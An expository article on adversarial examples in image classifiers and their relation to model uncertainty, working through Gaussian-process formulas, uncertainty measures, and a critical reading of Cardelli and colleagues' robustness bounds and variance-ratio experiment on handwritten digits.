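# Model uncertainty around an input and the adversarial examples near it

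## Adversarial examples, model uncertainty and the question that joins them

An adversarial example is an input close to one that a machine learning model classifies correctly, but which the model classifies differently. Usually someone makes it on purpose by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Model uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains after training about which model is right, and therefore about what to predict for a given input. Some researchers think the two are connected, with adversarial examples lying where the training data don't determine how the model behaves. If so, a system that measures model uncertainty could warn of an attack. The evidence is mixed, partly because "connected" can mean several different things.

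### An image and its neighbourhood

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and for every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. This contradicted the common assumption that a network which recognises an image also recognises everything within a tiny radius of it, since an imperceptible change does not turn one object into another.

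The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image recognition network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's error, then moved every pixel by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The new image is $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$, where $x$ is the original image, $J$ the measure of error that training minimises, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the size of the step.

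An image's neighbourhood, written $T$, is the set of images that an attacker may change it into. For the panda, it could be all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.007. Other neighbourhoods limit the total change or restrict it to a small patch. A classifier is robust at an input if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, so robustness depends on the choice of $T$.

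Trying random points in the neighbourhood is a poor test of robustness, because robustness depends on the worst point in $T$, which can be very unlike the typical one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

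Definitions of "adversarial example" vary somewhat. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that no precise definition exists and that the most common one also requires a high score on the wrong label. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, include "garbage" images as well, which resemble nothing in the training data but still receive a confident label. The core idea has not changed, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a natural input, a small crafted change and a wrong output.

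### The posterior, and two sources of doubt

Many different models can fit the same training data, and the Bayesian approach gives each one a weight. It starts with a prior, a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data, and reweights each model by how well it fits the training set. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The posterior mean is the average of the models' predictions under this distribution, and a classifier chooses its label from it. The posterior variance at an input measures how far the individual models' predictions spread around that mean.

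That spread reflects model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce it by ruling out more models. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels. Gal and Smith give the examples of a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and of a fair coin. A model's best prediction for the next toss is a one-half probability of heads, however many tosses it was trained on.

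### Gaussian processes, where the formulas are exact

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. Formally it is a collection of random variables, one for the function's value at each input, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user specifies it by a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. The standard account is the chapter *Regression* in the textbook by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. For a new input $x_*$ it gives

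$$\text{posterior mean:}\quad \bar f_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\text{posterior variance:}\quad V[f_*] = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $y$ contains the observed targets of the training points, $k_*$ contains the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $K$ contains the kernel values between the training inputs. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$ accounts for observation noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$.

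The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets. The vector $k_*$ gives more weight to training points that are similar to the new input under the kernel. The inverse matrix keeps two nearly identical training points from counting double and discounts noisy observations. In the variance, $k(x_*, x_*)$ is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the subtracted term is the amount by which the training inputs reduce it. Under many common kernels, $k_*$ is close to zero far from all training data, so almost nothing is subtracted and the variance returns to about its prior level.

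For example, suppose there is one training point, the data are noise-free, and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. At distance $d$ from the training point, the posterior mean is $e^{-d^2/2}$ times the point's target, and the variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. The variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

The targets $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Relabelling the training point from +1 to −1 would flip the sign of the mean everywhere and leave the variance unchanged. In practice, people often tune the kernel's settings on the targets, so the labels can influence the variance indirectly. An attack succeeds when the mean crosses from one label to another, and the variance does not indicate when this happens. Any link between the mean and the variance must come from the kernel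 and the positions of the training inputs, which both formulas use.

### Bayesian neural networks, where they are not

The exact formulas are for Gaussian process regression. A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea to its weights, using a distribution over them instead of one fixed set. Gal and Smith note that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width approaches infinity.

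Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a deep network's weights, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle across it. Gal and Smith describe it as the "gold-standard", though it scales badly to large datasets. Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and fits the member closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout, a form of variational inference that takes little compute, switches off random units at prediction time and treats the outputs of repeated passes as predictions from different models. Ensembling trains several networks from different random starting points and treats each as one draw from the posterior.

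These shortcuts tend to underestimate the posterior's uncertainty. Smith and Gal point out that variational methods are known to do this, because they fit one cluster of plausible weights and miss the others. A low uncertainty estimate from such a method may therefore mean that the plausible models agree, or only that the method covered too few of them.

### Measuring disagreement in a classifier

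A classifier outputs probabilities, and the usual measures of doubt for it are entropies. Write $p_\omega(y)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\omega$ gives to the label $y$ at the input in question, and $\bar p(y)$ for the average of these probabilities over the posterior, given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y) \log \bar p(y).$$

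It is high whenever the average is undecided, whatever the cause. To isolate model uncertainty one subtracts the average entropy of the individual models, again averaging over the posterior:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(p_\omega)\big].$$

This difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents the same split, with the expected entropy representing data uncertainty, as standard in several applications, including detecting inputs unlike the training data.

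Suppose the posterior consists of two equally plausible models, and each gives a probability that an image belongs to class 1. The numbers below use base-2 logarithms.

| Probabilities from the two models | Average | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
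| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

When both models output 0.5, the image is ambiguous according to both, and all of the uncertainty is data uncertainty. When one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the predictive entropy is still one bit, but almost all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty, because the two predictions are each nearly certain and contradict each other. A user who saw only the average could not tell these cases apart. In the last row, both models confidently predict the same answer, so every measure is low whether or not that answer is correct.

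*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports defects in mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and instead splits the variance of each label into $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ for the data and $\mathrm{Var}[p]$ for the model. For the pair 0.99 and 0.01, these terms are 0.01 and 0.24, so this split attributes most of the uncertainty to the model, much as mutual information does. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty and finds that they are all variants of mutual information. Smith and Gal show that $\mathrm{Var}[p]$, averaged over classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, up to a constant factor. Results for one measure should therefore often carry over to the other, although the approximation is loose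 when the models disagree strongly.

None of these measures of model uncertainty applies to the panda example, because GoogLeNet had one fixed set of weights, and the mutual information is always zero for a single fixed model. The 99.3% is GoogLeNet's confidence alone, and it doesn't show how other networks that fit the training data equally well would have classified the same image.

### Safety at each point and safety of the whole neighbourhood

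Uncertainty, as defined so far, is a property of a single input, whereas robustness is a property of a whole neighbourhood. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a set of ten inputs. At each input, a random function stays below a danger threshold with probability 0.85, and the ten values are independent. The function therefore stays below the threshold at all ten with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.197. Each input looks fairly safe, but the set probably contains a failure. For the whole set to be safe with probability 0.85, each input would have to be safe with probability of about 0.984.

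Assuming independence makes the example more extreme than most real cases. Nearby images are similar, so a function's values on them usually rise and fall together. If the ten values were perfectly correlated, the probability for the set would be 0.85 again, and for positively correlated Gaussian values it lies between 0.197 and 0.85. On the other hand, a real neighbourhood has infinitely many points, not ten.

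Cardelli and colleagues therefore define safety over the whole set. Let $z$ be the score that a function drawn from the posterior gives to the correct class, $x^*$ the original input and $\delta$ a tolerated drop. The input is safe with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now a small probability and no longer a step size, if

$$P\big(\exists x' \in T : z(x^*) - z(x') > \delta \mid \mathcal{D}\big) \le \epsilon.$$

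This applies to individual functions from the posterior, whereas a deployed classifier's label comes from their average. A drop of $\delta$ in the score also may not change the label.

### Three claims under one heading

The claim that adversarial examples and model uncertainty "go together" could mean at least three different things, and each can be true when the others are false.

According to the location claim, neighbourhoods that contain high posterior variance are easier to attack than those that don't. A common measure is the variance ratio, which is the highest posterior variance in a neighbourhood divided by the variance at its central point. The Gaussian process experiment that reported an alignment between low robustness and high local variance is relevant to this claim. But the label may change at a different point from the one with the highest variance, so a neighbourhood could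 be both uncertain and easy to attack even if the variance is low at the input the attacker chooses.

The detection claim is that the adversarial example itself has high uncertainty, so a system can flag it. Detectors that reject uncertain inputs rely on this claim. Smith and Gal give a reason to believe it. Natural images may lie on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and adversarial changes may push an image off that surface into regions where the model extrapolates. They also caution that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident also forces the mutual information down.

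Early evidence on whether networks share their mistakes is mixed. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and tested them on others with a different architecture or different training settings, which misclassified between 2% and 87.1% of them, depending on the pair. When this rate is low, the networks disagree about the altered digits, which could help detect them, but when it is high, they often fail together, though not always with the same wrong label. These networks were not drawn from a single posterior, so the comparison is only suggestive.

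The data-size claim holds that as the training set grows, a model becomes more confident about natural inputs, the kind its data source produces, than about artificial ones that someone has altered or constructed. Testing this requires retraining the model on sets of different sizes, which neither of the other claims requires. It also requires a definite measure of the gap in confidence, because different measures can give opposite results. Suppose the variance at a natural image falls from 0.10 to 0.01, while the highest variance in its neighbourhood, at an artificial input, falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 5, but the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. Because the model has become more confident about both inputs, a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.15 would catch the artificial one before the extra data but miss it afterwards.

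Cardelli and colleagues make all three claims in a single paragraph. They report that less robust patches of an image were associated with higher variance ratios, and read this as a relationship between adversarial examples and model uncertainty. They then infer from the effect of larger training sets that the model grows more confident about "natural" inputs than about "artificial" ones, and draw a conclusion about defences that set a threshold on variance. They measured variance ratios in neighbourhoods, which bear most directly on the location claim. The conclusion about detection also requires that the inputs attackers actually find are the ones with high variance.

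## The Gaussian process experiment on handwritten digits

Cardelli and colleagues report an alignment between two sets of numbers. The first set contains bounds on the probability that a small change to an image lowers the score of the correct class. The second contains the rise in posterior variance around the same images. What the comparison can show depends on how the researchers obtained each set.

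### The probability of a drop somewhere in the neighbourhood

Cardelli and colleagues define their safety measure $\phi$ as the probability that, for a function drawn from the posterior, the correct class's score $z$ is lower somewhere in $T$ than at the original input $x^*$ by more than $\delta$. They also define a stricter version, which counts rises as well as drops and adds up the changes over all classes, but they did not use it for the digits.

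Nobody can calculate $\phi$ exactly in general, because $T$ contains infinitely many inputs and mathematicians know the distribution of a Gaussian process's maximum only in a few special cases. Cardelli and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound:

$$\phi \le \exp\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\xi}\right), \qquad \eta = \delta - M - C,$$

which holds whenever $\eta$ is positive.

The quantity $\xi$ is the largest variance, over all inputs $x$ in $T$, of the difference $z(x^*) - z(x)$. It measures how much the change in value from the original input to another varies across the plausible functions. If those functions differed only by a constant, their values at each input would vary, but $\xi$ would be zero.

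$M$ is the largest drop in the posterior mean between $x^*$ and any other input in $T$. The larger this drop is, the less of the tolerance $\delta$ is left for random variation.

$C$ is the entropy term. A function has more chances to fall somewhere in a large and varied neighbourhood than at a single point, and $C$ accounts for that:

$$C = 12\int_0^{S/2}\sqrt{m\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,K D}{r}+1\right)}\,dr.$$

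Here $T$ is an $m$-dimensional cube with sides of length $D$. The distance between two inputs is the standard deviation of the difference between the function's values at them. The largest such distance in $T$ is $S$, and the constant $K$ limits how fast this distance can grow as the inputs move apart. "Entropy" means the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover $T$, not the predictive entropy of a classifier.

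The proof splits the difference $z(x^*) - z(x)$ into its mean and a random part that averages zero. It replaces the mean with its largest value, $M$, so a drop of more than $\delta$ requires the random part to exceed $\delta - M$ somewhere in $T$. The Borell–TIS inequality, a standard result on Gaussian processes, gives an upper bound of $\exp(-\eta^2/2\xi)$ on the probability that the maximum of the random part exceeds its expected value by more than $\eta$. That expected value is unknown, so the researchers use a theorem of Dudley's to obtain an upper bound on it, $C$.

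As an illustration with made-up numbers, let $\delta = 0.2$, $M = 0.05$, $C = 0.12$ and $\xi = 0.0001$. Then $\eta = 0.03$ and the bound is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. If the posterior mean falls a little more steeply, so that $M = 0.07$, while the variances and all other values stay the same, then $\eta$ drops to 0.01 and the bound rises to 0.61, which guarantees very little.

### How cautious the bound is

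Each step of the proof errs on the side of caution. The largest mean drop and the largest variance may occur at different inputs, for instance, but the bound combines them as if they occurred together. The entropy term adds far more slack than this. No distance in $T$ can exceed $\sqrt{m}KD$, which is $K$ times the cube's diagonal, so the fraction inside the logarithm is at least 2 over the whole range of integration and the square root is at least $\sqrt{m \ln 3}$. Multiplying by 12 and by $S/2$ gives $C \ge 6.29\sqrt{m}\,S$. Since $S$ is at least $\sqrt{\xi}$, it follows that

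$$C \ge 6.29\sqrt{m\,\xi}.$$

With two inputs, the tolerance left after the mean drop must exceed almost nine standard deviations of the difference for the formula to give any guarantee. With 25 pixels, it must exceed 31 standard deviations. A low bound is strong evidence of stability, but a high one may only reflect the limits of the proof method. Cardelli and colleagues called the bounds "tight" in the preprint's abstract but dropped the word from the abstract of the version published in 2019.

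Unlike trial and error, the bound covers every input in $T$, including those nobody tested. To get $M$ and $\xi$, the researchers bound the kernel on $T$ from above and below with simple functions, then carry these through the formulas for the posterior mean and variance. They can then split $T$ into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation, which narrows the gap between the upper and lower values. In the worst case, the computation needed for this refinement grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it makes sense to change only a few pixels at a time.

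### Two points in a plane

Cardelli and colleagues first tried the method on a problem small enough to check. They generated 128 training points with two input variables and noisy targets from a quadratic polynomial. They fitted a Gaussian process to these points and compared the origin with the point (3,3). The neighbourhood was a square that extended 0.1 in each direction.

The posterior mean is nearly flat at the origin, which is a saddle point, and the variance there is nearly constant. Around (3,3), the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. As expected, the bound was consistently greater at (3,3) than at the origin for $\delta$ between 0 and 0.2.

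The researchers checked the bound by drawing 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluating each at 2,025 evenly spaced points around the input. This tends to underestimate $\phi$ because a drop can fall between grid points. The bound overestimates $\phi$, so the true value should lie between the two. The gap was narrower at the origin than at (3,3), and they explain that higher variance generally makes the bound looser.

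The example shows that the bound works, but it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the mean, because the point (3,3) has both a steep mean and a high variance, and either alone would raise the bound. The bound is also loose. If it overstates the danger most where the variance is high, uncertain inputs will look less robust than they are, which would also affect the digit experiment.

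### Fourteen patches on three digits

For the digits, the researchers chose a kernel that imitates a neural network. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) showed that a deep, fully connected network with random weights becomes exactly a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The result extends an older one for a single hidden layer and gives a kernel for each depth. The ReLU kernel corresponds to networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

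Cardelli and colleagues scaled every image to length one before it entered the Gaussian process. In their main model, which had two hidden layers and no random bias, the kernel then depends only on the angle between two images. Let $\rho_0$ be the cosine of that angle, and $\rho_l$ the correlation that the kernel gives to the function's values at the two images after $l$ layers. Their formula then simplifies to

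$$\rho_l = \frac{\sin\beta + (\pi - \beta)\cos\beta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\beta = \rho_{l-1}.$$

Two digits with ink in mostly the same places therefore have strongly correlated scores, whatever their labels.

The analysis is exact for the Gaussian process but only approximate for a network of ordinary width. The approximation may still be useful. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* reports that as trained networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the matching Gaussian process, and that the Gaussian process's uncertainty correlated strongly with the networks' errors. These results are for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and not for images that an attacker had altered.

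The researchers took their kernel settings from that earlier work and trained on subsets of MNIST, treating classification as regression on the class labels. This keeps the posterior formulas exact, but it makes each class's score a regression output rather than a probability. Accuracy on the full test set ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. For most of the analysis, they used the best model they found with 1,000 training images.

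They then picked three test images at random and found distinctive points in them with SIFT, an older computer vision algorithm that also assigns each point a magnitude. They cut out up to five patches per image around these points, 14 in all. For each patch, the neighbourhood $T$ consisted of every image that differs from the original only inside that patch, and by no more than a fixed amount per pixel. They used two limits, 0.05 and 0.15, and plotted the bound on $\phi$ against $\delta$ for each patch.

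With changes of up to 0.05, most of the 14 patches had similar bounds. Raising the limit to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound for some patches, such as the fourth on the third image, but barely affected others, such as the third on the first image. Raising the limit also changed the order of patches 2 and 5 on the first image. Any claim that a patch is robust should therefore state the size of change it is robust to.

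SIFT's magnitudes did not clearly indicate which patches were robust. Cardelli and colleagues conclude that people designing attacks and defences should be careful about relying on such measures of importance. This is sensible advice, although 14 patches are too few to establish that no relationship exists.

Sampling could not be used to check the bounds for the digits. The grid around the point in the plane had 45 values per input variable, and the same grid over a patch of 25 pixels would have more than $10^{41}$ points. The digits therefore have no estimate from below, and the plots don't show how loose each bound is.

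### The variance ratio

For the comparison with uncertainty, the researchers computed the variance ratio with pixel changes of up to 0.15, and only for patch 1 of each of the three images. They repeated the calculation for training sets of 100 to 2,000 images and for kernels corresponding to networks with one to ten layers.

The ratios were modest. The scales on the three plots Cardelli and colleagues show run from about 1.2 to 2.2, from 1.02 to 1.16, and from 1.1 to 1.5. A ratio of 2.2 means the standard deviation at the most uncertain altered image is 48% greater than at the original, and a ratio of 1.16 means it is only 8% greater. None of the patches had extreme uncertainty next to a confidently classified digit.

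In these plots, the researchers found the highest ratios "perfectly aligned" with the robustness results, and they give patch 1 of the first image as an example of a less robust patch with a high ratio. The ratio also rose consistently as the training set grew, which is the basis of their claim about data size. Adding layers made the ratio fall rapidly to a plateau, and they suggest that rejecting inputs with high variance may therefore work less well for deeper networks.

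### How much the alignment can show

Three patches can be ordered in only six ways, so ranking them by robustness and by variance ratio would give the same order one time in six even if the two measures were unrelated. The researchers report variance ratios for only these three patches, although they had already computed bounds for the other 11 and had a method for computing the ratios.

Cardelli and colleagues also compare the maximum ratio for each patch with bounds from a different model. The bounds come from a model with two hidden layers and 1,000 training images. The ratio rises with training size and falls with depth, so the maximum probably comes from a shallower model trained on more data. The ranking of patches can also change with the size of the perturbation, so an alignment at 0.15 may not hold at 0.05.

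A more basic difficulty is that the two measures are not independent of each other. Let $s^2$ be the variance at the original image $x^*$ and $R$ the variance ratio, so that the highest variance in the neighbourhood is $Rs^2$, at some input $x_h$. The variance of the difference between the two scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}[z(x^*) - z(x_h)] = s^2 + Rs^2 - 2\rho\sqrt{R}\,s^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the posterior correlation between the scores. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so this variance is at least $s^2(1 + R - 2\sqrt{R})$. As $\xi$ is the largest such variance in the neighbourhood,

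$$\xi \ge s^2(\sqrt{R} - 1)^2.$$

For a fixed $s^2$, a high enough ratio must raise $\xi$, which worsens the bound. For example, $s^2 = 0.01$ and $R = 9$ give a $\xi$ of at least 0.04. The entropy term, which is at least $6.29\sqrt{m\xi}$, also worsens the bound by reducing $\eta$. High ratios would therefore coincide to some extent with low measured robustness even if no adversarial examples existed.

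The strength of this built-in link depends on the correlation $\rho$. The table gives the variance of the difference as a multiple of $s^2$, for ratios at the top of the three plots' scales and for the example above.

| Variance ratio $R$ | $\rho = 1$ (the minimum) | $\rho = 0.99$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
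| 9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

At the measured ratios, the guaranteed minimum is small. But the ratio still has a large effect if neighbouring images have highly correlated scores, as one would expect. At a correlation of 0.99, raising the ratio from 1.16 to 2.2 makes the variance of the difference almost ten times as large. At a correlation of 0.9, the same increase slightly more than doubles the variance. The paper does not report these correlations, so one can't work out how much of the alignment was inevitable.

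The result was not entirely inevitable, because $\xi$ depends on $s^2$ as well as on $R$, and the three original images may have had different variances. A low ratio also doesn't guarantee a low $\xi$. For example, a model with one input variable could have noise-free training points at −1 and 1, the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, and a neighbourhood that stretches from one training point to the other, with the original input at the centre. The variance is highest at the centre, where it is 0.35, so the variance ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. But the function is fixed at both ends, so the difference between its values at the centre and at an end also has a variance of 0.35. The ratio doesn't reflect this uncertainty because the uncertainty is at the original input.

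### What the labels contribute

Cardelli and colleagues took their kernel settings from earlier work. With these settings fixed, the posterior variance does not depend on the labels. Shuffling the labels of the training digits would therefore leave every variance ratio in the experiment unchanged, but the classifier would be right only about one time in ten, and the boundaries between its classes would lie in quite different places.

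Most of the robustness bound doesn't depend on the labels either. Both $\xi$ and $C$ come from the posterior variances and covariances, and the researchers choose $\delta$. Only $M$, the largest drop in the posterior mean, depends on the labels. The reported alignment may therefore be mainly a relationship between two summaries of the same covariance, which is computed without the labels. This is hard to tell because Cardelli and colleagues give only the total for each patch and don't report $M$ separately.

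*Regression* uses a one-dimensional example to show how labels indirectly affect the variance when someone tunes the kernel settings. With a short length-scale of 0.3, the fitted function varies quickly, the estimated noise is almost zero, and the uncertainty grows rapidly away from the data. A length-scale of 3 fits the same points with a slowly varying function and a lot of noise. Choosing between these settings requires the labels, and the choice changes the variance everywhere. But the settings are a few numbers that apply to the whole input space, so they can't mark where a particular 4 turns into a 9.

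### Why a high bound is not an adversarial example

Cardelli and colleagues did not run an attack to check whether the patches with high bounds contained adversarial examples. A high bound on $\phi$ means that the method couldn't rule out a large drop in the score of the correct class for many functions in the posterior. The label depends on the average over the posterior, which could stay stable while the individual functions vary.

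The looseness of the bound is another reason for doubt. In the plane, sampling suggested that the bound was looser at the more uncertain point. If the same is true of the digits, more uncertain patches would get worse robustness results partly because the method overestimates their risk more. The bound would then rise with variance even where the actual values of $\phi$ were equal.

The variance ratio rose with more training data. If a higher ratio generally went with lower robustness, this rise would suggest that more data makes a classifier easier to attack. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers report robustness bounds for only one training size. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, later found that robustness generally increased with the number of training points, although they studied sparse Gaussian processes,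 which approximate the full posterior using a smaller set of points. A ratio that ranks patches correctly within one model may therefore be a misleading way to compare models trained on different amounts of data.

### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would use a measure of robustness that isn't defined using the posterior variance. The natural choice is the smallest change to a patch that makes the posterior mean favour a different class. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of that change, and a guarantee on the mean's range over the neighbourhood gives a lower limit. Patanè and colleagues later developed guarantees for the model's decision and compared them with attacks, so methods for finding both limits are now available.

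The test would also need many more patches, on hundreds of images, with the variance ratio and the robustness measure computed for the same model, training set and perturbation size. Several patches per image would be especially useful, because patches on the same image share the same variance at the original input. Comparing them avoids one difference that could distort a comparison between images. Researchers could then test whether the ratio predicts the smallest successful change after accounting for how steeply the posterior mean falls.

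Shuffling the training labels would be a simple control. The variance ratios would not change, so if they predicted the original bound about as well after the shuffle as before, the alignment would reflect the geometry of the images and the kernel, and would be little evidence of where digits are easy to misclassify. It would also be worth recording the variance at the altered images that attacks find, as well as the highest variance in the neighbourhood, since the two can occur at different inputs.

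## What decides whether the label changes

For a Gaussian process classifier, researchers can calculate whether any input in a neighbourhood gets a different label, whereas the earlier bound for the digits only limits the probability of a drop in the score. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues published the first version of the classification method in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2020), and Patanè and colleagues later expanded it. With two classes and the usual link functions, the label depends only on the posterior mean, while the posterior variance affects how confident the classifier is.

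### From a score to a label

A two-class Gaussian process classifier gives each input a score $f$, which can be any number, and a link function turns the score into the probability of class 1. The probit link is $\Phi(f)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $f$. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.977.

The score is uncertain, so the classifier averages $\Phi(f)$ over the posterior. Suppose that at some input the posterior for the score is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $Z$ be a standard normal variable independent of $f$. The average of $\Phi(f)$ is then the probability that $Z$ is below $f$, or equivalently that $Z - f$ is below zero. Since $Z - f$ is normal with mean $-\mu$ and variance $1 + \sigma^2$, the probability of class 1 is

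$$\pi = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The denominator is always positive. A larger variance therefore shrinks the fraction towards zero and the probability towards one half, but can't carry either past it. The classifier chooses class 1 when $\mu$ is positive and class 2 when it is negative. For $\mu = 2$:

| Posterior variance $\sigma^2$ | $\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ | Probability of class 1 | Label | Output if the classifier abstains below 0.9 |
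|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.977 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.841 | class 1 | none |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.691 | class 1 | none |

Patanè and colleagues show that the logistic link, the other common choice, follows the same pattern. It does so because both links are symmetric, meaning that scores of $f$ and $-f$ give probabilities that add up to 1. The average probability is therefore one half when the posterior is centred on zero, and it rises or falls with the centre.

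An input of class 1 therefore keeps its label throughout its neighbourhood exactly when the posterior mean stays above zero there. This condition does not involve the variance ratio. In the earlier example, the noise-free training points are at −1 and 1, the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, and the label can be read from the sign of the regression mean. If both targets are +1, the mean is 1.07 halfway between the points and positive everywhere, so no neighbourhood contains an adversarial example. If one target is −1, the mean crosses zero at the halfway point, although the variance is the same as before at every input. In approximate posteriors for classification, the training labels have some effect on the variance, but the sign of the mean still determines the predicted label.

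All of this assumes that the label comes from the average over the posterior. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) instead analyses a classifier that draws one function from the posterior and uses the sign of its value. This classifier chooses class 1 with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. With $\mu = 2$, it would choose the wrong class about 12% of the time at a variance of 3 and about 30% at a variance of 15. Using a single trained network instead of an ensemble is closer to this case than to the averaged one.

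### When the classifier may abstain

Variance matters more if the classifier can decline to answer. The probability reaches 0.9 only if the mean is at least $1.28\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. With a mean of 2, the classifier answers only while the variance is below about 1.44, so it abstains in the last two rows of the table.

This lets an attacker stop the classifier from answering by raising the variance, without moving the mean. But high variance makes a confident wrong answer harder to obtain. The attacker needs a mean of −1.28 or lower where the variance is 0, −2.56 where it is 3, and −5.13 where it is 15. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to get past the threshold therefore has a reason to look for altered inputs with low variance.

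The threshold also can't separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. A mean of 0.5 with no variance gives a probability of 0.691, the same as a mean of 2 with a variance of 15.

### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, each class has its own score, and variance alone can change the label. Suppose the score of class A is exactly 1, while the scores of B and C are independent and normal with mean 0. A class's probability is the share of functions in the posterior that give it the highest score. If B and C have a variance of 1, class A has a probability of 71% and the others about 15% each. If they have a variance of 100, A has 29% and the others 35% each. A still has the highest mean, but it is no longer the most probable class, because its score must exceed two highly uncertain scores at once. The softmax link, which is standard for several classes, gives nearly the same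 result when the scores are far apart.

The example works because the classes differ in variance. If all scores were independent and equally uncertain, the class with the highest mean would also have the highest probability. That was the case in the digit experiment, where regression used the same kernel and training images for every class and so gave them all the same variance at a given image.

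Checking safety is also harder with more than two classes, because a class can fall below one half and still have the highest probability. Blaas and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 images of 3s, 5s and 8s. When they whitened a patch on the left of a 3, which made it look more like an 8, the probability of class 3 fell from 0.58 to 0.40. That drop would change the label if there were only two classes, but with three, 0.40 could still be the highest probability. The correct test is whether the original class stays more probable than its strongest rival at every input in $T$, a condition that Blaas and colleagues state explicitly. Comparing the original class's lowest probability with a rival's highest can make a safe $T$ look unsafe, since the two may occur at different inputs.

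### Searching a whole neighbourhood

The method for two classes finds the lowest and highest class probability in $T$. To find the lowest, it starts with lower and upper limits on the posterior mean and variance over the whole neighbourhood. Three of these four limits use techniques that Cardelli and colleagues developed for their probabilistic bound. The fourth is the lowest variance, and finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does so efficiently in general. Blaas and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on it by solving $2n + 1$ linear programming problems for $n$ training points.

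The algorithm then turns these limits into a limit on the class probability. With the probit link, it puts the lowest mean into the formula. It pairs a positive mean with the highest variance, which pulls the probability down towards one half, and a negative mean with the lowest variance, because a higher one would pull the probability up towards one half. For other links, it divides the possible scores into intervals and limits the contribution of each.

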